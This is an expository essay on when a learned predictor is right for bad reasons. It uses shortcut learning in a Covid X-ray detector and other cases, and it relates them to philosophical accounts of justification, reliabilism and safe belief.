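# When a learned predictor's reasoning is valid and not merely correct, and what human concepts contribute

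## How a predictor can be right for a bad reason

A predictor is a system that has learned from examples to give an answer for a new input, such as a diagnosis for an X-ray, a name for the animal in a photograph, or the next word of a sentence. Its answer can be correct even when it is based on something that does not support it. Computer scientists treat this as an engineering problem, because such a predictor tends to fail when conditions change. It also raises an old philosophical question about knowledge and inference, namely what reasoning needs besides a correct answer to count as valid. The two literatures now overlap, and much of the practical work tries to give predictors the concepts and rules that people use, in the hope that their answers will then have better grounds.

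### Training, features and held-out tests

Developers start with a collection of examples, each pairing an input with the answer they want, called its label. The predictor is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them in a neural network. A loss function ℓ measures how far the output for an example is from its label, and training adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the output for the i-th of n inputs and yᵢ is its label. The formula scores only how well the outputs match the labels, not how the function computes those outputs.

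A feature is any property of the input that a predictor can use. In a photograph of a cow, the animal's outline is a feature, and so is the green of the grass behind it. A neural network forms its own features from the pixels, and training keeps whatever lowers the loss. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that training will favour an incidental property over the intended one when the incidental property is closely correlated with the label and easier to learn. The link between such a property and the label is called a spurious correlation, which roughly means a link that a predictor should not rely on.

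Developers set aside some of the examples at random before training and test the predictor on those. This held-out test detects a predictor that has merely memorised its training examples, but it can miss other faults. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by at least three rules, using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on held-out pictures but fell to random guessing on new pictures in which location no longer matched the category, so it had learned the location rule.

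No held-out test could have revealed this, because two rules that agree on every input a source produces will get the same score on any sample from that source, however large. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training source but fails on data that differ systematically from it. They concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". People expect shape to matter, but nothing in the training pictures favoured it over location.

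The classic example of a shortcut is Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. He was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language, and *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) recounts that the trainer did not know he was giving them. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. Asking him more questions face to face would not have revealed this. Machine-learning researchers named a similar effect after him. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines it as correct predictions from the "wrong" features, and adds that standard validation does not detect it.

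### The Covid detector

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors to find out what information they relied on, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their Dataset I copied the structure of the training data behind the published systems. The negative images came almost entirely from one American hospital, which supplied 112,120 X-rays, none of Covid patients. All the positives came from a public repository of 408 images, 312 of them Covid-positive, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any systematic difference between the two collections, medical or not, was therefore a clue to the label. In an account by the University of Washington's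 Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this worst-case confounding, because a system can learn to recognise the dataset without learning anything about the disease.

Accuracy is useless on data like these, since a detector that always predicted "no Covid" would be right on 99.7 per cent of Dataset I. The study instead used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. By the study's own counts, a pure shortcut that recognised only which collection an image came from would have an AUC of about 0.9996 on Dataset I.

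*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave's doctoral thesis (2024), reports that a network trained on Dataset I reached an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset, but 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. The study describes this as a loss of half the predictive performance, which is right if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing, because the margin shrinks from 0.49 to 0.26. The team then trained on the Spanish images, their Dataset II, where they expected less confounding because positives and negatives came from the same region. The AUC was 0.995 on images from Dataset II and 0.70 on Dataset I.

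A drop like this does not prove that the network relies on a shortcut, and the team tested other explanations. One was that the network was too complex and had fitted noise, but simpler models did no better, and the thesis reports the same drop for nine further architectures, some of them designed for Covid detection. Another was that the task had changed. Images in scientific papers probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The team therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid, but the gap remained.

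Saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on a detector's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted image edges, the diaphragm, arrows drawn on the published figures, and laterality markers (letters that show which side of the patient is which). The style of these letters differed between the collections.

A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive but not how it uses the information, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the images directly. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. The output for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, or from about a million to one against Covid to roughly even. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, or from about 22,000 to one in favour to about 80 to one. A thousand swaps of random patches of the same size showed that editing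 alone was very unlikely to cause changes this large. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted odds of Covid.

These are single images, and the positive one stayed firmly positive without its marker, so the letter was only one of several grounds for the prediction. Some of the others may have been good. When the team trained a separate network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives, it altered markers and borders but also clouded the lungs, as the disease does, so there were real signs of Covid to learn. DeGrave and colleagues nonetheless infer, without measuring it directly, that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from those signs. Half the performance was lost at new hospitals, and some of the rest may depend on shortcuts that also work there. Networks can detect a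 patient's sex from an X-ray and whether the beam passed from front to back or from back to front. In the team's tests, they did both at the unfamiliar hospitals with an AUC of about 0.95 or better. If men are more often Covid-positive at both the old and new hospitals, a detector can use sex as a shortcut at both without losing performance. Testing on outside data is therefore a better check than testing on held-out data, but a predictor can still pass it for bad reasons.

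These systems seem to have done little harm. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", though one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals for purposes that remain unclear.

### How common the problem is

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of research on spurious correlations, retell the story of the horse and then write, "Modern machine learning models are no different." They are describing what such models are prone to, not how often the models rely on spurious correlations. A single rate would be hard to interpret anyway, since so much depends on how people collected the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast, in four collections of Covid X-rays. Both turned up in the collection that computer scientists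 had assembled, and neither turned up in the three that medical professionals had curated. This is encouraging, though those three may contain other shortcuts.

Similar cases have turned up beyond Covid. DeGrave's thesis cites a skin-cancer detector with European approval that relied partly on the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin, and detectors of collapsed lungs that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after recognising the condition. Better data would not fix every case. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* found the effect to be widespread in systems that learn without labels to flag unusual inputs, and traced it mainly to the structure of the models, which could not pick up the relevant features however many examples they had. There is also no settled remedy. In April 2026, the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever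 Hans* was still comparing correction methods under the conditions that make the problem worst, scarce data and strong spurious correlations.

### Right, usually right, and right on good grounds

Suppose the Covid detector receives an X-ray of a patient who has Covid and outputs "Covid". The answer is right, and a laboratory test can confirm it. The detector's reliability is the share of its answers that are right in a stated range of cases, and it varies greatly with the range. The detector is almost always right for images like those in its training collection, but much less often in Valencia. If the output depended on the style of a letter at the edge of the film, the detector's grounds do not support its answer, and neither the laboratory test nor the track record would reveal that.

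If a disease affects 2 per cent of patients, a model that hardly ever reports it will be right nearly all the time, even if its outputs have little or no connection with who is ill. Vandenburgh (2023) gives this example in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. He uses the Covid detector to argue that users of a reliable system may still not be in a position to know that an output is correct, because it may be correct only by luck.

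The marker is an easy case, since nobody would defend it as evidence of disease. DeGrave describes a harder one to the Allen School. A system might judge from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and infer that Covid is more likely, because the disease is more common in older patients. "The shortcut is not wrong per se," he says, but he objects that the association is unexpected and not transparent. Age is some evidence of Covid, but a doctor who asked for a reading of the lungs has instead received an inference from age, and may count age twice, once knowingly and once through the system's prediction. So people who call a predictor's reason bad may mean that it isn't evidence, or that it is a kind of evidence they didn't ask for and didn't know they were getting.

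### Two senses of "reasoning" and two of "valid"

In his thesis, DeGrave uses "reasoning processes" to mean the mechanisms by which a system, such as an X-ray classifier, generates its predictions, without implying conscious thought. The designers of older medical software could identify these mechanisms by reading the program. For example, programmers wrote the M1000 ImageChecker, which American regulators approved in 1998 for screening mammograms, to look for clusters of at least three bright spots and for line segments radiating from a common point. With a neural network, investigators have to infer the mechanism from experiments such as the marker swap.

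For language models, "reasoning" can also mean the steps a model writes out before its final answer, called its reasoning trace. Anyone can read a trace and check it line by line, which nobody can do with millions of adjustable numbers. But the trace is itself an output of the model, and even a flawless one may not match the computation that produced the answer. A trace can also contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. The Covid detector writes no trace, so its "reasoning" can only mean its computation.

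"Valid" is ambiguous as well. In logic, an argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises by their form alone, whether or not the premises are true. We can turn the Covid detector's shortcut into an argument that is valid in this sense: every X-ray with this style of marker comes from a Covid patient; this X-ray has this style of marker; therefore it comes from a Covid patient. The argument is valid even though its first premise is false. A radiologist who sees haziness in both lungs and concludes that the patient probably has Covid has a good reason, but her conclusion does not follow by form, since other illnesses cloud the lungs too. In everyday speech, reasoning like hers is valid because the grounds support the conclusion and being right is not just luck. The Covid detector's reasoning is invalid in this everyday sense, because the style of a letter on the film has no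 bearing on the state of the patient's lungs.

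## Correct by luck, reliable, or known

On a traditional analysis, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave two counterexamples in which a justified belief is true only by luck. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true, and he correctly deduced it from something he had good reason to believe. But he does not know it, because his evidence was about the coins in Jones's pocket and his belief is true because of the coins in his own.

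Vandenburgh borrows a simpler case from Bertrand Russell. A clock has stopped at 8:14, and someone who has no reason to suspect this looks at it when the time happens to be 8:14. She has a justified true belief about the time, but a minute later the same clock would have misled her. A doctor who relies on the Covid detector can be in a similar position. The detector's test results give her good reason to believe its output, and the patient does have Covid, but the output was based on the style of a letter on the film. Vandenburgh points out that the cases differ because reading a clock is normally a good way to tell the time and this person happened to look at a broken one, whereas the detector's method relies on luck for every answer.

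### Reliable processes

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that whether a belief is justified depends on what causes it. He imagines Nelson, who comes to believe a complicated mathematical truth through confused reasoning. Mathematical truths are necessary, so the belief could not have been false, but it is unjustified because a faulty process produced it. On Goldman's theory, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not know that the process is reliable or be able to state a justification. This makes the theory attractive for neural networks, whose outputs users can seldom explain.

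The stopped clock poses a problem for reliabilism because two descriptions fit what the person did. Reading a clock is a reliable process, but reading this clock is not. Critics call this the generality problem. Rabinowitz (2006) explains in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* that we must identify the process that produced a belief before we can use it to assess the belief.

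Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies reliabilism to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. He contrasts it with the view that people are justified in believing an output only if someone can show how the algorithm arrived at it. On his own view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time. He means a propensity to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and a good track record is only a sign of that. He groups such signs, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types:

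- **Technical performance**, such as low error rates, validation against clinical data and tolerance of new conditions.
- **Scientific practice**, meaning how well the designers have built the field's concepts, theories and expert knowledge into the algorithm.
- **Social scrutiny**, such as debate, testing and replication by the communities that accept or reject the algorithm.

No single indicator establishes that a predictor is reliable, and how much each indicator counts depends on the context. A predictor can also be reliable in one place but not another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local clinicians' best diagnosis.

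Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It had an AUC of 0.954, which Durán loosely treats as about 95 per cent of faces correctly classified. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still calls it unreliable, because reliability in his sense requires much more than accuracy on a test. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang drew on no body of knowledge that connects it with the distance between someone's eyes.

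### The elbow joint

An experiment with a robotic arm shows how accuracy can mislead even when the measurement is sound. The experiment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and observing the results. Some researchers in this field hope to build everything such a system knows out of predictions. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) states this as the hypothesis that all knowledge reduces to predictions about one's own stream of sensations and actions. But nobody would count every prediction as knowledge, and Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, ask whether accuracy is enough to identify those that qualify.

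They recorded a person steering a robotic arm through a manipulation task and trained two predictors on the angle of the elbow joint, C. At each time step t, the target was a weighted sum of future angles, C(t+1) + 0.99·C(t+2) + 0.99²·C(t+3) + .... The weights shrink gradually, so the target mostly reflects about the next two and a half seconds. The predictors had the same target, learning rule and settings, and differed only in how they encoded the arm's observations. One learned to anticipate, with an output that rose before the elbow angle rose and fell before it fell. The other's output just followed the present angle, but it had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

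The likely reason is that the weights add up to 100, so while the elbow keeps still, the target is 100 times the present angle, and a predictor that copies the present will be almost exactly right. But it misses changes in the angle, which a bionic limb's controller needs to have predicted. Kearney and Pilarski conclude that a reliabilist would have to call the copying predictor the better candidate for knowledge, although it does not predict anything.

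This single trial with one joint does not refute reliabilism. A lower error than a rival's is not enough to make a predictor reliable, and a reliabilist can reply that Kearney and Pilarski scored the wrong thing. If the predictor is meant to show when the arm is about to move, the score should count correctly anticipated movements, and the copying predictor would fail. That reply is fair, but a reliabilist who makes it concedes that someone has to decide what the predictor is for before its accuracy means anything.

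Kearney and Pilarski have a more general objection. A predictor that outputs random values will sometimes be exactly right, so its error at a single moment doesn't show how good it is. Measuring its error in every possible state is not feasible. Measuring it in only some states requires choosing which ones, and they write that "there is nothing in the world which privileges one set of states over others". The Covid detector did much better on images from its training source than on those from Valencia, and we can't say which result better reflects its reliability until we know where it will be used.

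Even that may not be enough, because a single patient belongs to many groups. She may be over seventy, a smoker, and X-rayed in bed, and the detector may do well in some of these groups and badly in others. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) describes it as having no unambiguous way to assign a probability to an individual case that belongs to classes with different probabilities. Kearney and Pilarski infer that accuracy alone cannot determine whether a prediction is justified. Their argument also fits a more modest conclusion, that "reliable" is short for "reliable over these cases" and that anyone who uses the word should explain why these are the right cases.

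### From trust to safe belief

Vandenburgh thinks that a predictor can be reliable over the right cases and still not deserve trust. He takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief, as when a doctor accepts its diagnosis without looking further. He allows that people can also use an output as one consideration among several, but his argument does not cover that weaker reliance.

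Vandenburgh then adds a principle that several philosophers defend: one should believe something, stop inquiring into it and act on it only if one knows it. It follows that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. The principle is open to doubt, because a hospital acts sensibly when it isolates a patient because she probably has Covid, even if nobody there knows that she has it. He states his conclusion only for those who accept the principle, but people who reject it can still use the rest of his argument as an account of what it takes to get knowledge from a predictor.

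The argument continues that knowledge requires safe belief, meaning belief that could not easily have been false. Ernest Sosa introduced this condition in 1999 as a conditional, which *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) writes as Bφ □→ φ, or "if the agent were to believe φ, φ would be the case". Vandenburgh works with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Let d(w, w′) measure how different a world w′ is from the actual world w. A belief is safe if it is true in every world w′ where the person holds it and d(w, w′) is smaller than some limit ε. The belief about the time is unsafe because in a very similar world she looks at the stopped clock at 8:15. When someone goes by the Covid detector, her belief is safe if the patient has Covid in all the similar worlds where the detector outputs "Covid".

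Suppose a network uses a shortcut to tell gulls from warblers, checking only whether there is water in the picture. It correctly labels a gull over water, but it would also have output "gull" for a warbler in the same place. According to Vandenburgh, the two situations are similar, so the belief that this is a gull is unsafe, even if gulls are nearly always over water and the network is nearly always right. The same reasoning applies to an X-ray detector that would output "Covid" for healthy lungs if the background resembled that of a Covid patient's image.

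This step holds only if the shortcut is strong enough to produce the output by itself. When DeGrave and his colleagues moved a marker onto a negative X-ray, the detector still favoured "no Covid", though only barely, so the marker was not quite strong enough. A predictor can therefore give some weight to a bad feature without making the user's belief unsafe, and one has to test each case to see whether the belief is safe.

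### Buses, barns and SARS

Legal theorists often discuss the Blue Bus case. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence about whose it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the buses in the city. Blaming the company seems likely to be right about four times in five, but most people think a court should not hold it liable on this evidence alone. One explanation is that the verdict would lack safety, since another company's bus could easily have caused the crash and a person relying on the percentage would still have blamed Blue Bus. Vandenburgh suspects that some predictors provide only this kind of evidence, because developers train them to maximise accuracy and the easiest way to do that may be to exploit background statistics.

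*Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) disputes this lesson, objecting that the standard versions of the case give too little information to work out how strong the evidence is, and that all evidence is probabilistic. Both points are reasonable, since the company's share of the buses doesn't show how carefully its drivers drive, and eyewitnesses make mistakes too. But the two kinds of evidence still differ, because what an eyewitness reports depends on which bus she saw, whereas the company's share of the traffic would have been 80 per cent whichever bus had crashed.

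A famous example of an unsafe belief comes from Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). A man called Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in full view, and says that it is a barn. He is right, but he doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Most people would say that Henry knows it is a barn until they hear about the façades, and then they take it back. Goldman's explanation is that a person knows something only if he can tell the actual situation apart from any relevant alternative in which it is false. The possibility that Henry is looking at a façade would normally be remote, but in this district it is relevant, and he could not tell a façade from a real barn from the road.

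Vandenburgh's machine-learning counterpart is a Covid detector that works well except that it mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Suppose it flags every patient with either disease and nobody else. In a hospital where SARS accounts for one positive in a hundred, a doctor who relies on the detector is almost always right. In a hospital where it accounts for thirty in a hundred, a patient with Covid could easily have had SARS instead, so even the doctor's true beliefs are unsafe. Vandenburgh proposes counting a possibility as nearby if its probability, given the detector's output, is above some threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent, SARS is a distant possibility in the first hospital and a nearby one in the second.

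The detector may receive the same image and do the same computation in both hospitals, just as Henry looks at his barn the same way whether or not there are façades down the road. Vandenburgh himself says that Henry has "the right belief for the right reason". Safety therefore covers two kinds of luck, one in the grounds for an answer and one in the surroundings. The gull network, whose answer doesn't depend on the bird, has the first kind. Henry has only the second, and it would be odd to call his reasoning bad because there are façades nearby.

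### Which situations are nearby

All of these verdicts depend on which situations count as nearby. Vandenburgh argues that the average difference between pixel values fails as a measure of nearness. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the world would have been almost the same, but nearly every pixel might have changed. And if a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's X-ray, the pixel distance between those two images would be zero, although a great deal would have had to happen for the replacement to occur.

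The method in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2020) finds the training examples within a distance ε of a new input, both in the raw data and in the network's hidden layers, which represent the input in terms of features the network has learned. If all of these neighbours have the label that the network predicts, the system reports "I know". If only some do, it reports "I may know", and if none do, or there are no neighbours, it reports "I don't know". As ε shrinks towards zero, every answer becomes "I don't know", and as it grows without limit, every answer becomes "I may know". Virani and his colleagues choose the value that yields the most "I know" reports on a validation set.

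The method is useful for flagging inputs unlike the training data, but it is unlikely to expose a shortcut. A network that has learned to recognise which collection an X-ray came from will tend to place images from the same collection close together. In the Covid data, nearly all of an image's neighbours would then have the same label, and the system would classify its prediction as known.

Vandenburgh's probability threshold avoids the trouble with pixels but has two problems of its own. If the Blue Bus company ran 99.9 per cent of the buses, the possibility that another company's bus was responsible would fall below any ordinary threshold, and the belief that Blue Bus was responsible would count as safe, even though the evidence would be no more connected to the crash than before. The threshold also needs a rule for dividing up the possibilities. If ten different illnesses each caused 3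 per cent of the detector's positive results, each would fall below a threshold of 5 per cent, although 30 per cent of the positives would be wrong.

The gull network raises a more serious difficulty. If 99 in 100 of the birds photographed over water are gulls, then a warbler over water is improbable, and by the threshold that made SARS a distant possibility in the first hospital, the warbler should be distant too. Vandenburgh counts it as nearby because he imagines exchanging the bird while keeping the background fixed. He seems to be using two standards, one based on how probable a situation is and the other on which parts of it we can vary independently, and they can give different results for the same picture. He knows that the second needs defending, because birds and backgrounds are not independent in nature, and he admits that it is hard to decide how to model the process that generates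 the images. But the case against shortcuts depends mostly on this decision, since the network's error rate is the same whichever standard we use.

Goldman anticipated the problem in 1976, when he asked whether a façade is a relevant alternative if the only façades are in Sweden, or if Sweden once had a single façade that no longer exists. He left open whether there is a correct set of alternatives, but said he was attracted to the view that there is not. On that view, whether Henry knows depends partly on what the person describing him has in mind.

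Recent work on language models leaves the vagueness in place but shows that one can run tests despite it. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) consider questions with no checkable answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and ask over what range of circumstances a recommendation remains supported. Their procedure first repeats the question ten times, then rewords it or reverses the order of the options, then narrows it (to engineering students, say), and finally widens it or moves it to a related case such as school pupils. A recommendation that changes in the first two rounds receives no warrant, one that holds through every round receives strong warrant, and two grades lie in between.

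They deliberately don't define which variations are "reasonable", and note that philosophers have been just as reluctant to define nearness. But they usefully require testers to decide whether a variation is reasonable without considering whether it changes the recommendation. In their main experiment, a separate model followed fixed instructions to write the narrower and wider questions, and they used all of them. They tested seven models on 100 questions. For all seven, recommendations with stronger warrant tended to be those on which people, asked independently, agreed with one another. The association was statistically significant for six of the models.

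People can agree on something false, and Vardi and Sedoc distinguish warrant from truth. A model with a fixed bias towards laptops would pass every round. So their certificate can detect a recommendation that depends on the wording of the question, but not one that depends on a bad reason the model applies consistently.

### The reliabilist's reply

Reliabilists can reply that much of this case targets a position they do not hold. Goldman's 1976 account already required a reliable mechanism to produce true beliefs, or at least avoid false ones, in relevant counterfactual situations. Durán treats reliability as a propensity rather than a record, and he would hardly call a detector reliable if its performance collapsed at the next hospital. Choosing which worlds count as nearby is also no easier than choosing the cases over which to measure reliability, so safety faces a version of the problem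 that Kearney and Pilarski raise. And when an explanation method shows that a detector responds to a patient's shoulders, reliabilists can treat that as a warning that the detector may fail elsewhere, without making good grounds a separate requirement.

The newest version of the theory, in Ferrario, Facchini and Durán's *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), goes further. Its indicators of reliability include tests on outside data, stress tests for foreseeable changes in the data, and "evidential fit", which means that the features a system uses are relevant and adequate for its task. A Covid detector that reads markers would do badly on all three. In practice, a reliabilist and Vandenburgh would ask a hospital for much the same evidence before it installed a detector.

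They still disagree about what that evidence is for. Suppose a shortcut holds at one hospital and will continue to hold, so the detector is right 99 times in 100 there. If evidential fit is only a sign of reliability, its absence stops mattering once there are better signs, such as years of good results, and the doctor is justified. If evidential fit is part of what "reliable" means, the detector is unreliable even though it is nearly always right, and the word no longer means that most outputs are true. Durán's treatment of the face classifier leans towards the second view, and his definition leans towards the first. The first view is more distinctive, and it implies that a prediction can be justified even when the grounds that produced it are bad.

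Medicine provides some support for accepting this. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because clinical trials have shown that the drugs work. Alex London first drew this comparison in 2019, and Ratti and Zuchowski's *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) develops it into a reliabilism for machine learning, in which developers manage opacity through testing instead of removing it. But Ratti and Zuchowski also point out that a system that learned to recognise Covid from the symptoms common in one year may fail as the virus mutates. Its users can anticipate the failure only if they know that it relies on those symptoms, or can connect what it has learned with what they know about the disease. It is hard to know which tests to run without some idea of a predictor's grounds.

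### The user's justification and the predictor's

Most of these writers are asking about people. Vandenburgh requires a doctor or another user to be in a position to know that the output is correct, and Durán asks whether a human agent is justified. Ferrario and his colleagues add a third party, such as a patient, who is justified in accepting a conclusion that a doctor and a system reached together if the interaction between the two is reliable. A doctor's involvement does not guarantee that reliability. Ferrario and his colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI systems did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone, and did worse in prediction tasks.

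Users can lack good grounds for trusting a predictor even when it is excellent. Rabinowitz discusses an old objection to reliabilism, in which a person forms true beliefs through a reliable power of clairvoyance, yet we hesitate to call those beliefs justified. A doctor who installs an excellent detector without any information about its quality is in much the same position. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that people should defer to a system only if it has been shown to be reliable and suits the domain, and that distrust is otherwise rational.

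Language models give users another way to be right by luck, because they supply reasons along with their answers. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had models improve the performance of software in two technical domains and explain their choices. In the domain where the models could observe few of the causes, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the other, the explanations did better by 30 points. Someone who accepts a successful recommendation because of a mistaken explanation is much like Gettier's Smith, with a true conclusion and a false premise. Asking a second model to check the first may not help. According to *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), a model's output gains no support from passing through another model or a software tool unless someone has made a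 new observation, and better models would not change this. A reliabilist would reject the claim about better models, since a more accurate model is a more reliable source. But the warning is sound where both models have learned the same mistake.

Other writers ask about the predictor's own justification. Virani and his colleagues treat a classifier's output as its belief, and Kearney and Pilarski treat a prediction as an assertion about the world. Writers disagree about whether AI systems literally have beliefs or make assertions. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) counts predictions among the most clearly belief-like states that AI systems have, while *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) maintains that generative systems have no mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025)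 takes the intermediate position that language models reliably pass on what people have already justified but have no access to the reasons.

We can assess a predictor's grounds without settling whether its output is a belief. Goldman's central thought was that the standing of a belief depends on the process that produced it, and a process also produces a predictor's output. Our assessment of the predictor can differ from our assessment of its user's belief. A doctor may be justified in relying on a detector with years of good results at her hospital, although it works by reading markers. Another detector may read the lungs exactly as a radiologist would and still leave its user without knowledge, because the ward is full of SARS patients. The first detector reasons badly and the second reasons well, but we can't determine this from whether the user has justification or knowledge.

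## Whether a predictor that never errs can still reason badly

The detector that reads markers makes mistakes, if only in Valencia, and those mistakes exposed its bad reasoning. A predictor that makes none is harder to judge. "Never errs" can mean that a predictor is right on a whole test set, on every case it will ever be given, or on every input it could receive. The wider the range, the fewer bad grounds could produce correct predictions across all of it.

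### Agreement on a test set

A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this is common. They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, which sets things such as the network's starting numbers. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the test set, 75.9 per cent, give or take 0.11 points, but their scores varied much more on stress tests such as distorted images. Scores also varied more among networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina when the photographs came from an unfamiliar type of camera.

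An epidemic is a simpler example. In the standard model, an infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and remains infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.3 if β is 0.5 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10. Both versions fit the first few weeks of data equally well, but at the peak, about 23 per cent of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 40 per cent in the second.

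The early data don't favour either version, just as the test set doesn't favour any of the fifty networks. A developer who installs one of these networks is choosing more or less at random, so whether it copes with distorted images is a matter of luck.

### Agreement on every case that anyone meets

Wider testing exposes many of these differences, as it did with the Covid detector. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a case where it could not. Suppose that staff at every hospital position sick patients slightly differently from healthy ones. One detector uses the position of the body and another uses the appearance of the lungs. Both give the same answer for every patient, so we cannot distinguish them by their test results. Testing at more hospitals would not help, because position differs with disease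 in the same way at all of them.

A patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person would show whether the predictor relies on signs of disease or on positioning. If illness and positioning are correlated everywhere, no such patient will occur naturally, so investigators have to create the case. They could edit signs of disease into a healthy person's image without changing the body's position. They could also look for a ward that positions everyone the same way, though finding one would mean the correlation doesn't hold everywhere. Either way, they need to know something that the test results don't contain, such as what the disease looks like or where the correlation is likely to fail.

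The first detector reasons badly despite its perfect record. It is right only because of a staff habit, which a new protocol could change. A reliabilist can correctly say that position is excellent evidence in this world, but a hospital has good reason to care whether the detector depends on such a habit.

### Agreement on every possible input

A sick patient in the position typical of healthy patients is a possible input, even if no such patient ever appears. So a predictor that is right on every possible input can't be using position in place of disease. It is harder to say what else could be wrong with its reasoning.

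Vandenburgh gives an example of a predictor that receives two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to report whether x is 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 when z is greater than 0.5.

| x | y | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The answer always equals x, even though the calculation also uses y, which has nothing to do with the question. Vandenburgh concludes that a belief based on this predictor is safe, and that an explanation which flags y is only weak evidence of a fault. That seems right, because y changes z but never the answer. But if someone entered −2 for y when x is 1, z would be 0.4 and the answer would be wrong. The answer would also be wrong at x = 1, y = 1 if further training changed the 0.3 to −0.6. A predictor that ignored y would be right in both cases. So the claim that this predictor is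 right on "every possible input" holds only if the list of inputs is fixed and nobody alters the predictor.

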